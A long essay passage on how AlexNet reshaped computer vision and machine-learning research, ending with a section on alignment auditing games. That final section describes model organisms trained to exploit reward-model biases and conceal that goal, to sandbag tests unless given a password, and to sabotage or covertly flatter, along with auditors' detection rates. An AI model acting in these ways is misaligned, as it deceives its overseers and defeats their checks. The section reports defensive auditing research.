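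The 15-point lead over the Amsterdam system reflects both R-CNN's network and the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs it had also learned from. Those photographs may partly explain why the gains varied by category. The gains were largest for birds (31 points) and dogs (30 points), and only five or six points for sofas, trains and televisions. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included 120 breeds of dog. But R-CNN's ability to learn from extra photographs was itself an advantage over SIFT, which couldn't do so.

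An experiment on the 2007 test bears most directly on the workshop's question. Without any fine-tuning, the features the network had learned from classification scored 46.2%, compared with 33.7% for the deformable part model. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.2%, and the box correction to 58.5%. So just over half of the final lead came from features learned for classification alone.

R-CNN kept a good deal of older vision research. Selective search and SVMs came from the standard method, and the deformable part model inspired the box correction. This may have made R-CNN easier for vision researchers to accept, since they could replace the features and keep using much of what they knew. The system was slow, taking 13 seconds per photograph on a graphics card, but others soon built on it. A team led from Singapore used the R-CNN framework to win the 2014 ImageNet detection contest among systems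 trained only on the supplied data.

### One trained network for many tasks

Transfer is the use of a trained network on a task other than the one it was built for. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested transfer on tasks progressively less like the network's original one. They used OverFeat, a New York University network similar in design to AlexNet and trained only on the ImageNet contest images. Without retraining it, they took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers for each photograph and trained a simple SVM on them.

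The table compares their results with the best earlier methods that did not use a convolutional network. The last column shows their results when they also trained the SVM on cropped and rotated copies of the images and rescaled the features. The first row gives mean average precision, and the others give accuracy.

| Task | Best earlier method | ImageNet features | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
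| PASCAL VOC 2007, 20 kinds of object | 71.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| 200 species of bird | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7% | 74.7% | 86.8% |

Without the altered copies, the borrowed features won only on PASCAL VOC, the task most like ImageNet. They needed the copies to win on the other three tasks, and the earlier methods may not all have used such copies. However, those methods were specialised systems, and some used information that the borrowed features did not. The best earlier method for birds used labels for the parts of each bird, and the best for flowers used outlines that separated the flower from its background.

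Razavian and colleagues also tested the ImageNet features on finding other photographs of the same building or object, a task where SIFT had been very successful and they expected to lose. The features did better than other compact descriptions on every collection except one of sculptures, though the comparison left out systems that check the geometry of a match. They concluded that anyone who proposed a new recognition method had to compare it with deep features and a simple classifier, whereas two years earlier neural network researchers had still needed to show that their own methods could compete.

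### Software and downloadable weights

Training AlexNet took a million labelled images, two graphics cards and most of a week. Using a trained network takes much less. Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley released their program together with the weights of their retrained AlexNet. The program ran on ordinary processors, at about 40 images a second on an eight-core machine, so a group without a graphics card could still use the features.

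They showed that this helped people with little data. On Caltech 101, the collection Li had built as a student, they trained a classifier on the network's features from 30 images per category. It was 86.9% accurate, compared with 84.3% for a system that combined five hand-designed features. An earlier two-layer convolutional network, not trained on ImageNet, had reached 65.5%.

The same group then wrote Caffe, a faster library that anyone could use and modify for free. As Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, explain, it separates the description of a network from the code that runs it. A user lists the layers in a text file, and the library does the calculations on a processor or a graphics card. To try a network with one more layer, a researcher only had to edit the file. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks* (2015) notes that Caffe also came with trained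 models, including AlexNet, and that these made research reproducible. (The licence for the AlexNet weights ruled out commercial use.)

Other groups began to share their weights in the same way. Simonyan and Zisserman built their 2014 contest entry on Caffe and published their two best networks. Girshick and colleagues downloaded one, used it in place of AlexNet in R-CNN, and fine-tuned it as before. Their score on the 2007 PASCAL VOC test rose from 58.5% to 66.0%, although the new network took about seven times as long to run.

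This exchange shows why progress in one laboratory spread so quickly to others. Oxford had worked on classification and Berkeley on detection, yet the Berkeley team gained 7.5 points without designing or training a new network from scratch. Researchers could use a trained network as it was or train it further on their own data. They could also use a better hand-designed feature that an expert had published, but they had to fit it into their own systems, and it didn't improve with their data.

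### Why downhill steps were enough

The workshop's third worry was that training might stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a very different set of weights would make it much lower. Nobody could rule this out for a network with 60 million weights.

The reassurance came from experiments in which many groups trained networks from different random starting weights, with different software, and reached low errors. If poor local minima were a common problem, at least some of the careful replications should have ended far from the original result. The Berkeley group's result did differ by 2.2 points, but that gap had a more ordinary explanation. In 2017 Malik wrote that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that the method is robust, but he found the practical evidence compelling and was content to leave the explanation to theorists.

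The worry was not baseless, though. He and colleagues start from the observation that deeper networks are harder to train, and their remedy was to change the network. In an ordinary network, a block of layers must compute its whole output from its input x. In theirs, the block computes only a correction F(x), and the network adds the input back:

y = x + F(x)

If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, it only has to push its weights towards zero. An ordinary block would have to learn to copy its input exactly, which is much harder. With this change, networks of 152 layers trained well enough to win the 2015 contest, and the team also trained one with 1,000 layers on the small images of CIFAR-10. So researchers learned to design networks that the method could train, even though they couldn't fully explain why it works.

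### Companies, conferences and other fields

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up their company hoping that a large technology firm would buy it to hire them, and Google did so within months of the contest. According to Understanding AI, Hinton worked at Google for the next decade while keeping his post in Toronto, and Sutskever left after a few years to co-found OpenAI. Companies won the ImageNet contest in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Nvidia's graphics cards became standard for training networks, and the firm's market value rose from under $10 billion in 2012 to over $3 trillion in 2024.

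In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which was devoted to deep learning. Its reviewers already accepted that neural networks were worth studying. Within a few years it ranked with the two older leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The older conferences also changed. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, identified the ten most distinctive terms in every abstract from the three conferences between 2013 and 2022. They then compared how often each ICLR term appeared at ICLR and at the two older conferences in the same year. The gap narrowed over the decade. This may be because reviewers began to favour deep learning, because authors sent the same kind of work to all three conferences, or both.

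Outside vision, each field changed after deep learning produced results on that field's own problems. Low error in classifying photographs gave Go players and translation researchers no reason to be impressed. Speech recognition had begun to change before 2012. In 2013 the London company DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a network that translated English into French about as well as established systems. It processed a sentence one word at a time and used no convolution. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, followed in 2017 and doesn't depend on convolution either.

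The rest of science followed later. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications. The number grew steadily until about 2015 and exponentially after that. They also sorted the techniques by purpose. Some, such as linear regression, help a researcher understand how one thing depends on another. Others, such as deep networks, predict well but are hard to interpret. From 2015 to 2021, deep learning displaced the interpretable techniques even in health and the social sciences, which had traditionally valued them.

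### How much of this AlexNet caused

In computer vision, there is a strong case that AlexNet caused the move to deep learning. Researchers tested the result and published what they found within about a year. R-CNN used AlexNet's design, and many contest entries from 2013 and 2014 cite the AlexNet paper as a main source. It is hard to think of another event in late 2012 that would have made so many vision groups switch at once.

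It is much less clear how long the change would have taken without AlexNet. The ImageNet photographs were public, graphics cards were cheap, and Cireşan and his colleagues had already trained deep convolutional networks on such cards. At least nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate within a year, which suggests that many groups could have used the method and had mainly lacked a reason to try it. If so, someone else might have produced a similar result in 2013 or 2014. But researchers can also go years without seeing a reason to try a method. We can't settle the question from a history that happened only once.

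AlexNet's part in the wider spread is harder to trace. It brought people, money and confidence to the field, and later systems for games and language also relied on backpropagation, graphics cards and large amounts of data. But the founders of ICLR had worked on neural networks for decades and might well have started a conference anyway. The upturn in publications that Méndez Isla and colleagues found came about three years after the contest. By then researchers also had free software, better networks and successes in several fields, and a count of publications can't separate the effects of these from AlexNet's.

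Bao and colleagues treat AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift, citing a 2015 *Nature* review that called it the catalyst. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that review, so it is hardly independent evidence. Bao and colleagues' own data are more useful because they show what happened to researchers who were already established when deep learning arrived.

### Researchers who changed direction and researchers who did not

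They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and recorded their papers at the two conferences up to 2022. For each year in which a researcher published, they calculated a persistence score from 0 to 100, which measures how similar that year's papers were to the same person's earlier ones. To compare papers, they used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents the paper's meaning. A small set of papers tends to look less similar to a large set than to another small one, so they compared random samples of equal size and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The typical score was about 41.

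Their measure of impact is a paper's citation rank, as a percentile, among all papers at the same conference in the same year. In simplified form, the regression is

impact = β₁P + β₂(P × A) + controls + aᵢ + gₜ + e

P is the persistence score, and A is 0 before 2013 and 1 from 2013 on. The constant aᵢ accounts for stable traits of researcher i, such as talent, so the model compares each researcher with themselves in other years. The constant gₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone in year t, and e is the unexplained part. The controls are the researcher's results in the previous year and the number, citation record and familiarity of that year's co-authors.

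Before 2013, persistence, or staying close to one's earlier work, had no detectable link with impact (β₁ was −0.002). From 2013 on, researchers who scored ten points higher on persistence had papers that ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations (β₂, the additional effect, was −0.177). The reported standard error of 0.052 gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 2.8 points. The same ten-point difference was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year.

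This effect is small, and the whole model explains only about 3% of the variation in impact. The model covers 2,739 researchers, because the others did not publish often enough at the two conferences to have all the measurements. When estimated separately for each year, the effect was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and clearly different from zero only in 2022. By then language models and much else had changed the field, so little of the effect can be a direct response to AlexNet.

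Productive researchers changed direction more slowly. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher. Members of larger teams, and of teams that had worked together before, were also more persistent. Ten more percentile points of earlier citation success were associated with only 0.15 more points of persistence. Bao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that prolific researchers had the most to lose from a change. However, this part of their analysis covers all 20 years together, so it shows who tended to persist in general, not who resisted deep learning specifically.

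They did not assign researchers to persist or adapt, and they say that none of their methods identifies a causal effect. A promising idea or a gifted student, for example, might both lead a researcher to change topic and raise their citations. When they instead matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked alike before 2013, the persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their matches. The difference in impact was about one percentile point in the expected direction, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34).

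Some researchers also disappear from the data. In 2012, 1,398 members of the group published at the two conferences, but in 2015 only 588 did. Those who left tended to have published little, and persistence before 2013 did not predict who left. The estimate would be slightly stronger, at −0.193, if the leavers had continued at their earlier level of impact, and would vanish if they had all had no impact. Bao's team consider the second assumption unrealistic because other researchers kept citing the leavers' older papers.

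Part of the effect came from some topics being in fashion. When the team ranked each paper only against others on the same topic in the same year, the effect shrank by about a fifth. They can't tell how much of the rest reflects better work and how much reflects the changing taste of reviewers and readers at two conferences that were turning to deep learning.

The persistence score also does not measure whether someone adopted deep learning. A researcher who had trained neural networks since 2003 and kept doing so counts as persistent, and one who moved from SVMs to another method unrelated to deep learning counts as adaptive. The team also split researchers at the median by how close their earlier work was to deep learning. The closer half published slightly more after 2013, at 1.65 papers a year against 1.50, and if anything changed direction slightly less.

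## Whether AlexNet was an exemplar in Kuhn's sense

Vision researchers copied AlexNet, but an exemplar in Kuhn's sense is more than a result that people imitate. His account suggests four conditions: researchers accept the result as a solution, they solve new problems by analogy with it, they teach with it, and rival schools decline. Kuhn did not present these as a checklist, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book is about natural sciences such as physics, astronomy and biology. Machine learning is at least half engineering, so if AlexNet fits the conditions poorly, the reason may be that Kuhn's account doesn't suit the field. Cristianini, who applies Kuhn to AI in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a field often conveys its assumptions and values through its choice of success stories. New success stories then bring new goals, methods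 and expectations.

### The four conditions

Kuhn's exemplars are solved problems, but the solutions need not be complete. He wrote that a paradigm's success is at first largely a promise, which later research fulfills. AlexNet's winning entry still had a top-5 error of 15.3%, but vision researchers accepted AlexNet as an exemplar in this sense by about 2014, after other groups had repeated the result and extended it to object detection.

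R-CNN, the Berkeley detection system, is one good example of a new problem solved by analogy. It divides a crowded photograph into small regions and runs a retrained AlexNet on each, much as Huygens treated a solid pendulum as many small ones. The parallel is imperfect because an Amsterdam system had already divided photographs this way and described the regions with SIFT. AlexNet contributed a much better way to describe each region.

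Outside vision the analogies are looser. A pendulum and a water tank obey the same law, but French sentences and photographs of leopards have little in common. Researchers who moved from one to the other saw both as inputs with desired outputs, which a large network could learn from examples. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) considers whether something deeper connects the uses of neural networks. It notes that unification in physics often works because different phenomena turn out to be effects of the same few entities and processes. Neural networks might have such a basis if they worked like brains, but researchers have repeatedly chosen designs that work over designs that resemble a brain. The analogy from AlexNet gave researchers an approach to try on new problems, but no law to explain why it should succeed.

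There is less evidence on teaching. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that student courses in AI often ignore the older techniques completely, but this doesn't show whether students learn from AlexNet. Caffe is better evidence, because a beginner could run its copy of AlexNet, alter it and run it again, much like an exercise at the end of a textbook chapter. Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based largely on 45 interviews, that training large networks takes tacit knowledge, intuition and trial and error. People usually pick up such skills from worked examples, as Kuhn thought scientists did. A survey of course syllabuses would be stronger evidence of whether students learn from AlexNet.

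Koch and Peterson also measured the decline of rival schools. They took 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues and searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels for words associated with five approaches to AI. They used a statistical model to estimate the rate at which papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed about flat.

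If a method keeps producing 150 papers a year while its field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 3,000, its share falls from 15% to 5% with no drop in output. Kuhn's losing schools gradually disappear, but the older methods lost their standing at the leading conferences and kept much of their use elsewhere. According to Koch and Peterson, millions of data scientists and academics still use them where a deep network is impractical or where they care about something besides accuracy. In 2020 Dotan and Milli still named causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning as areas in which other types of model were often better.

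### Network, contest or scaling

Researchers after 2012 might have imitated AlexNet itself, the ImageNet dataset with its contest, or the practice of making a learned model larger and testing it on a benchmark.

Researchers did not copy AlexNet's architecture for long. Residual networks overtook it within three years, and Fishman and Hancox-Li report that by 2022 the five most accurate models on ImageNet were all transformers. Transformers came from work on translation, and nothing in their design imitates the visual cortex. Researchers must therefore have kept something more general from AlexNet than its layers.

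The ImageNet dataset also changed minds. Dotan and Milli quote Jia Deng's recollection of how sceptics received it in 2009: "If you can't even do one object well, why would you do thousands". After 2012 many people took the value of large datasets for granted. But the contest's format came from PASCAL VOC and DARPA, and a dataset supplies only a problem, while an exemplar also needs a solution.

Scaling has the strongest claim to have lasted. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis of the computation used for well-known results in machine learning. Before 2012 the amount doubled about every two years (1.4 times a year), and afterwards about every three and a half months (roughly 11 times a year). Because the analysis covers key results, it describes leading researchers more than ordinary ones. People also drew the lesson of scaling from many results, and only two comparisons supported it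 in October 2012. Scaling is also closer to a method than to a solved problem.

An exemplar in Kuhn's sense is a solved problem, which includes both the problem and its solution. It therefore makes most sense to treat the ImageNet contest and AlexNet together as the exemplar, and scaling as part of the paradigm that researchers built by copying it. This would also explain why neither the contest nor deep networks had much effect alone. The contest ran for two years without a deep network and changed little, and Cireşan's deep networks won contests on traffic signs and Chinese characters without persuading vision researchers to adopt the approach.

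### One score for both sides

Kuhn's incommensurability thesis, his most disputed idea, fits AlexNet badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises it as the claim that theories from different periods suffer from deep failures of comparability. If rival paradigms don't fully share a standard, no single test should be able to decide between them. Yet in 2012 both sides submitted their answers to the same server and accepted its scores.

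Dotan and Milli divide Kuhn's incommensurability thesis into three parts. The first is about meaning, since "mass" does not mean quite the same thing in Newton's theory as in Einstein's. The second is about observation, since people who hold different theories may see different things in the same experiment. The third is about which problems matter and what counts as a good solution. Dotan and Milli set aside the first two because a type of model is not a theory about the world and its users need no special language to describe it. They argue that the disagreement over problems and standards remains.

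They borrow an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Newton's early theory of light concentrated on refraction, and Christiaan Huygens's on interference. An experiment on refraction might favour Newton, but anyone who used it to choose between the theories would also be deciding that refraction was the more important problem. On this view, using ImageNet to choose between methods likewise meant deciding that performance with large amounts of data and computation mattered more. Suppose that method A reaches 60% accuracy with 10,000 training images and 70% with a million, while method B reaches 45% and 85%. B would win a contest with a million images, but someone who works on rare diseases and has few labelled scans may reasonably prefer A.

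The figures for 2010 support this. PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20 categories, and the ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. ImageNet had 74 times as many images, but only about 1.5 times as many per category. The total probably matters more to a deep network, because it learns one set of features from all the categories together. With hand-designed features, images from one category could help a program recognise another only as negative examples.

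This is a good argument about what the contest rewarded, but it doesn't explain why the sceptics changed their minds. The contest used a large dataset before any deep network entered, and the sceptics accepted it while their own methods were winning.

Dotan and Milli note that for its first two years ImageNet ran as a "taster" competition alongside the better-established PASCAL VOC. PASCAL VOC is therefore the fairer test of their argument, since it was small and the sceptics had used it for years. R-CNN won there by a wide margin. Dotan and Milli could reply that R-CNN had first trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Whether that is a fair advantage on a small benchmark is a question about standards, which can't be settled by detection scores. Vision researchers evidently decided that it was fair, and their decision shows the shift towards data-rich evaluation more clearly than the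 2012 contest does.

The practice of ignoring how much computing a method uses predates AlexNet. In the 1980s, DARPA's speech recognition contests counted wrong words, regardless of the computer used. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows whether a method needs only a few. Koch and Peterson write that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. AlexNet's success probably hastened this change, which also had other causes.

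The field did lose one standard, which some sceptics had held: that research should explain how to build a vision system. The contest gave no marks for explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, major revolutions supposedly change a field's goals and methodological standards, and in this respect 2012 qualifies. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, makes the related point that scores alone cannot explain why a community chose a particular benchmark. The two sides shared a measure of success at classifying photographs, which is more common ground than Kuhn's thesis would suggest, but they had never agreed on how much that success should count.

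### A new practice without an agreed theory

In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, Kriegler (2022) compares computer vision with Kuhn's four phases: a period before any paradigm, normal science, crisis and revolution. He concludes that current deep learning methods "cannot fully constitute a paradigm for computer vision" in Kuhn's sense.

AlexNet's history doesn't fully fit Kuhn's account of a revolution. In that account, a crisis comes first, as findings accumulate that the old paradigm can't explain. By the 2012 contest, the best score with hand-designed features had stalled for about a year, which is hardly a crisis. Kriegler describes researchers as eager to accept the new models after technology-driven advances. A paradigm in the broad sense also includes theory, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Deep learning had a clear goal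 and one dominant value, accuracy, but very little theory.

The older methods had more theory behind them. Koch and Peterson point to two bodies of theory from the 1980s and 1990s that weighed accuracy against other considerations. One dealt with how much data and computing time a program needs to be approximately right with high probability. The other linked a model's performance on new examples to its simplicity. Neither gave much guidance on networks with millions of weights, which often predict better when they are larger.

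Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained about this in 2017, when they accepted a NeurIPS prize for their 2007 paper on kernel methods, the family that includes SVMs. They recalled that the "NeurIPS rigor police" had kept them honest in 2007, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun was furious and answered that refusing to use a method that works better because nobody yet has a theory of it is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, ended a paper on improving the transformer by attributing the success of the improvements "to divine benevolence". François Chollet, who wrote a widely used deep learning library, told Koch and Peterson that people in his field were doing engineering, not science.

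All this counts against calling deep learning a paradigm in the broadest sense, but much less against calling AlexNet an exemplar, because Kuhn held that exemplars can guide research where agreed rules are missing. Researchers who can't derive a good network from theory have to start from one that worked, and after 2012 many vision researchers started from AlexNet.

### From benchmarks to a monoculture

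Koch and Peterson place AlexNet in a longer history of how AI researchers judged one another's work. From 1956 until the 1980s, they argue, the field resembled a set of philosophical schools. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, and neither could prove the other wrong. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the research they funded, so they relied partly on a speaker's body language and on whether the other grantees in the room looked confused.

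In 1987 DARPA ran a speech recognition contest with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program used hand-written rules, while the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which calculates the most probable sequence of sounds and words behind a recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. It won decisively the following year, when five more teams joined. A benchmark had helped settle a dispute between schools 25 years before AlexNet, even though everyone knew its measure was crude.

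With benchmarks, researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence is, newcomers could see what counted as a contribution, and funders could see whether there was any progress. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of the field's later speed, but they also hold it partly responsible for what they call a monoculture. In their view, AI research made large gains by concentrating on ever-larger neural networks, but lost variety as a result.

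Koch and Peterson explain the mechanism in terms of incentives. When a paper needs the best score to be noticed, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. A new approach must beat a method that many people have tuned for years. Large companies had a further reason to stay with scaling, because its gains were fairly predictable. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable", whereas adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement. Companies also came to supply most of the money. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, by Koch and Peterson's figures, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

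The study's own history limits how much of this can be blamed on benchmarks. From 1987 to 2012, researchers used benchmarks while decision trees, SVMs, Bayesian models and neural networks each had years of popularity. The methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could prefer one because they could interpret it or prove things about it. The variety shrank only when one method began to improve with scale and the others did not. A revised version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because nobody could interpret the networks, slower forms of judgement such as peer review became harder to apply.

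That seems a better account. It fits both the paper counts and the interviews, but neither shows what researchers would have found if they had spread their efforts more widely.

### Critics and defenders of benchmarking

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe what the field may be missing in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which means that a trait evolves for one use and later becomes important for another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become important later, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they score badly. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks put such ideas at a disadvantage, and they give machine translation as an example. Researchers had neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural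 ones became competitive around 2014.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, lists AlexNet as an example of benchmark-driven engineering. He argues that such work shows which methods score well but leaves open why they do. AlexNet's experiments support his argument, since removing a layer could not separate the effect of depth from that of computation.

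He would rather have researchers start with an idea about how networks learn, work out what it predicts in a real network, and check whether that happens. One of his examples starts from a proof that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, ordinary training of a simple model gradually moves towards the boundary with the widest gap, the same one an SVM finds. If deep networks behave similarly, the gap should keep widening after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Two researchers tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which required neither a record score nor a large computer, and found that the gap did keep widening.

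A third complaint concerns the benchmarks companies advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and concludes that they work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as measurements. This is a fair criticism of much current marketing, but it applies less well to ImageNet in 2012, when academic organisers chose the task, kept the test labels private and had no product to sell.

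Few of the critics want to abolish benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues state that benchmarking was not a mistake, and ask for other kinds of evaluation alongside it, as well as long-term funding and protected venues for work that doesn't fit a leaderboard. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, suggest keeping benchmarks diverse by adding ones on which a model's score is hard to predict from its existing scores. They write about AI systems that assist in research, but the rule would have suited vision too, because a benchmark that ranks every method just as ImageNet does gives researchers little added reason to try a different method.

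Hardt defends benchmarks but accepts all the usual charges against them, including narrow research, gaming of the scores and an advantage for large companies. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that progress in AI has been real and has come mainly from competition on benchmarks. The statistician David Donoho went further in 2017, writing, as Campolo reports, that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied shared tasks and hidden test data systematically.

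A problem with Donoho's evidence is that researchers may build benchmarks mainly where they already expect progress. Lotfi and colleagues quote Recht making nearly this point in a reply to a later paper of Donoho's. Recht compares machine learning to a vast search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". If so, the successes are genuine but poor evidence about what benchmarks would do for a problem nobody yet knows how to score.

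AlexNet's history partly supports both camps. Around 2000, SVMs did better on benchmarks and most researchers avoided neural networks, which is the kind of loss Lotfi and colleagues have in mind. In 2012, a benchmark result led researchers to take neural networks seriously, though the method was unfashionable and reviewers had sometimes dismissed it. This was possible only because a few people had kept working on neural networks while other methods scored better.

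## What alignment research could copy

Computer vision changed its methods after 2012 partly because of conditions that nobody in the field had planned, such as cheap graphics cards. Researchers deliberately created other conditions: a test that rival groups accepted, answers hidden from entrants, and code and trained networks that others could reuse.

Alignment researchers can arrange all of this themselves, and they have started to in alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

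ImageNet could score answers against labels because almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a leopard. A test of auditing has no ready-made labels, since nobody can look at a language model and say whether it has a hidden goal. Researchers get around this by training a model organism, an AI model deliberately given a known flaw, and handing it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

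### The auditing game

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues proposed this kind of contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often finish training a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human raters. Reward models have biases, and sometimes give high scores to answers people don't want. The goal of the team's model organism was to produce whatever reward models score highly, and to keep quiet about it.

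Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training, which had three parts:

1. The developers trained the model on invented documents that described about 50 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for numbers with needless decimal places.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers, but left out five.
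3. They trained it not to reveal the goal under questioning.

The five omitted biases served as a check. If the model exploits a bias it has only read about, it has probably learned something more general than a list of habits. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Marks (2025) counts among the model's strengths the fact that some of its bad behaviour arose purely by generalisation. He also lists weaknesses: the unusual training made the model odd in ways unrelated to its goal, the model sometimes got confused about what a reward model is, and an auditor who found one of the invented documents would understand most of the answer at once.

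*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. This was encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how well teams would do on other models.

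The game had no harmless models, so a team lost nothing by being suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as well. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

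A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours, and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Taylor and colleagues describe that second score as worse than chance, though coin tosses would do no better half the time. Retraining worked better as a remedy than as a test, because training on one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance but sometimes improved the harmless models too.

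Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result on an easier problem. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but didn't train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Concealment is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the two games also differed in their auditors, methods and type of flaw. Taylor and colleagues say that ten model organisms, five of them from a practice round, and one team of auditors can't support any statistical guarantee.

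### Auditors who can play again

More games would help, but they are hard to run with human auditors. Someone who has learned the answer can't play the same game again, auditors differ in skill, and there aren't enough experts for a large sample. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic therefore used AI agents as auditors. These are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Each new copy of an agent starts with no information from earlier attempts, so researchers can repeat a game as often as their budget allows.

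*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results for three agents. The first, an investigator, played the hidden-goal game with access to chat, the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. It won 13% of the time, and its main fault was fixating on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of its runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read through its many suspicious transcripts.

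Repeating the game also let the team measure how much a tool helped, by comparing the investigator's success rates with and without it. In this game, tools for searching the training data and for inspecting the model's internals helped most.

The team had only one hidden-goal game, so it used the same game to develop the investigator and to score it. ImageNet's secret test labels had prevented this kind of reuse. The team took precautions against overfitting, but the 13% and 42% results may still be too high. The agents also had problems that people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

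### Public model organisms

At first nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the game, because the model organism was not public. In their December 2025 replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download, and released the result with its training data. Their training method was simpler than the original team's. Their copy also exploited the five omitted biases, and after the last part of training it almost never revealed its goal.

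The copy was not equivalent to the original, however. Auditors can have a model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. This revealed something about the hidden goal in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost nothing in the copy. When the Berkeley group rebuilt AlexNet with small changes, its error rose by about two points, whereas rebuilding this model changed which auditing methods worked at all. A tool that succeeds against one model organism therefore needs testing against others, even ones with the same goal.

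AuditBench is a suite for doing that. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, or 56 in all. The behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to admit the behaviour, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the other half. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of trials and models trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger method lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

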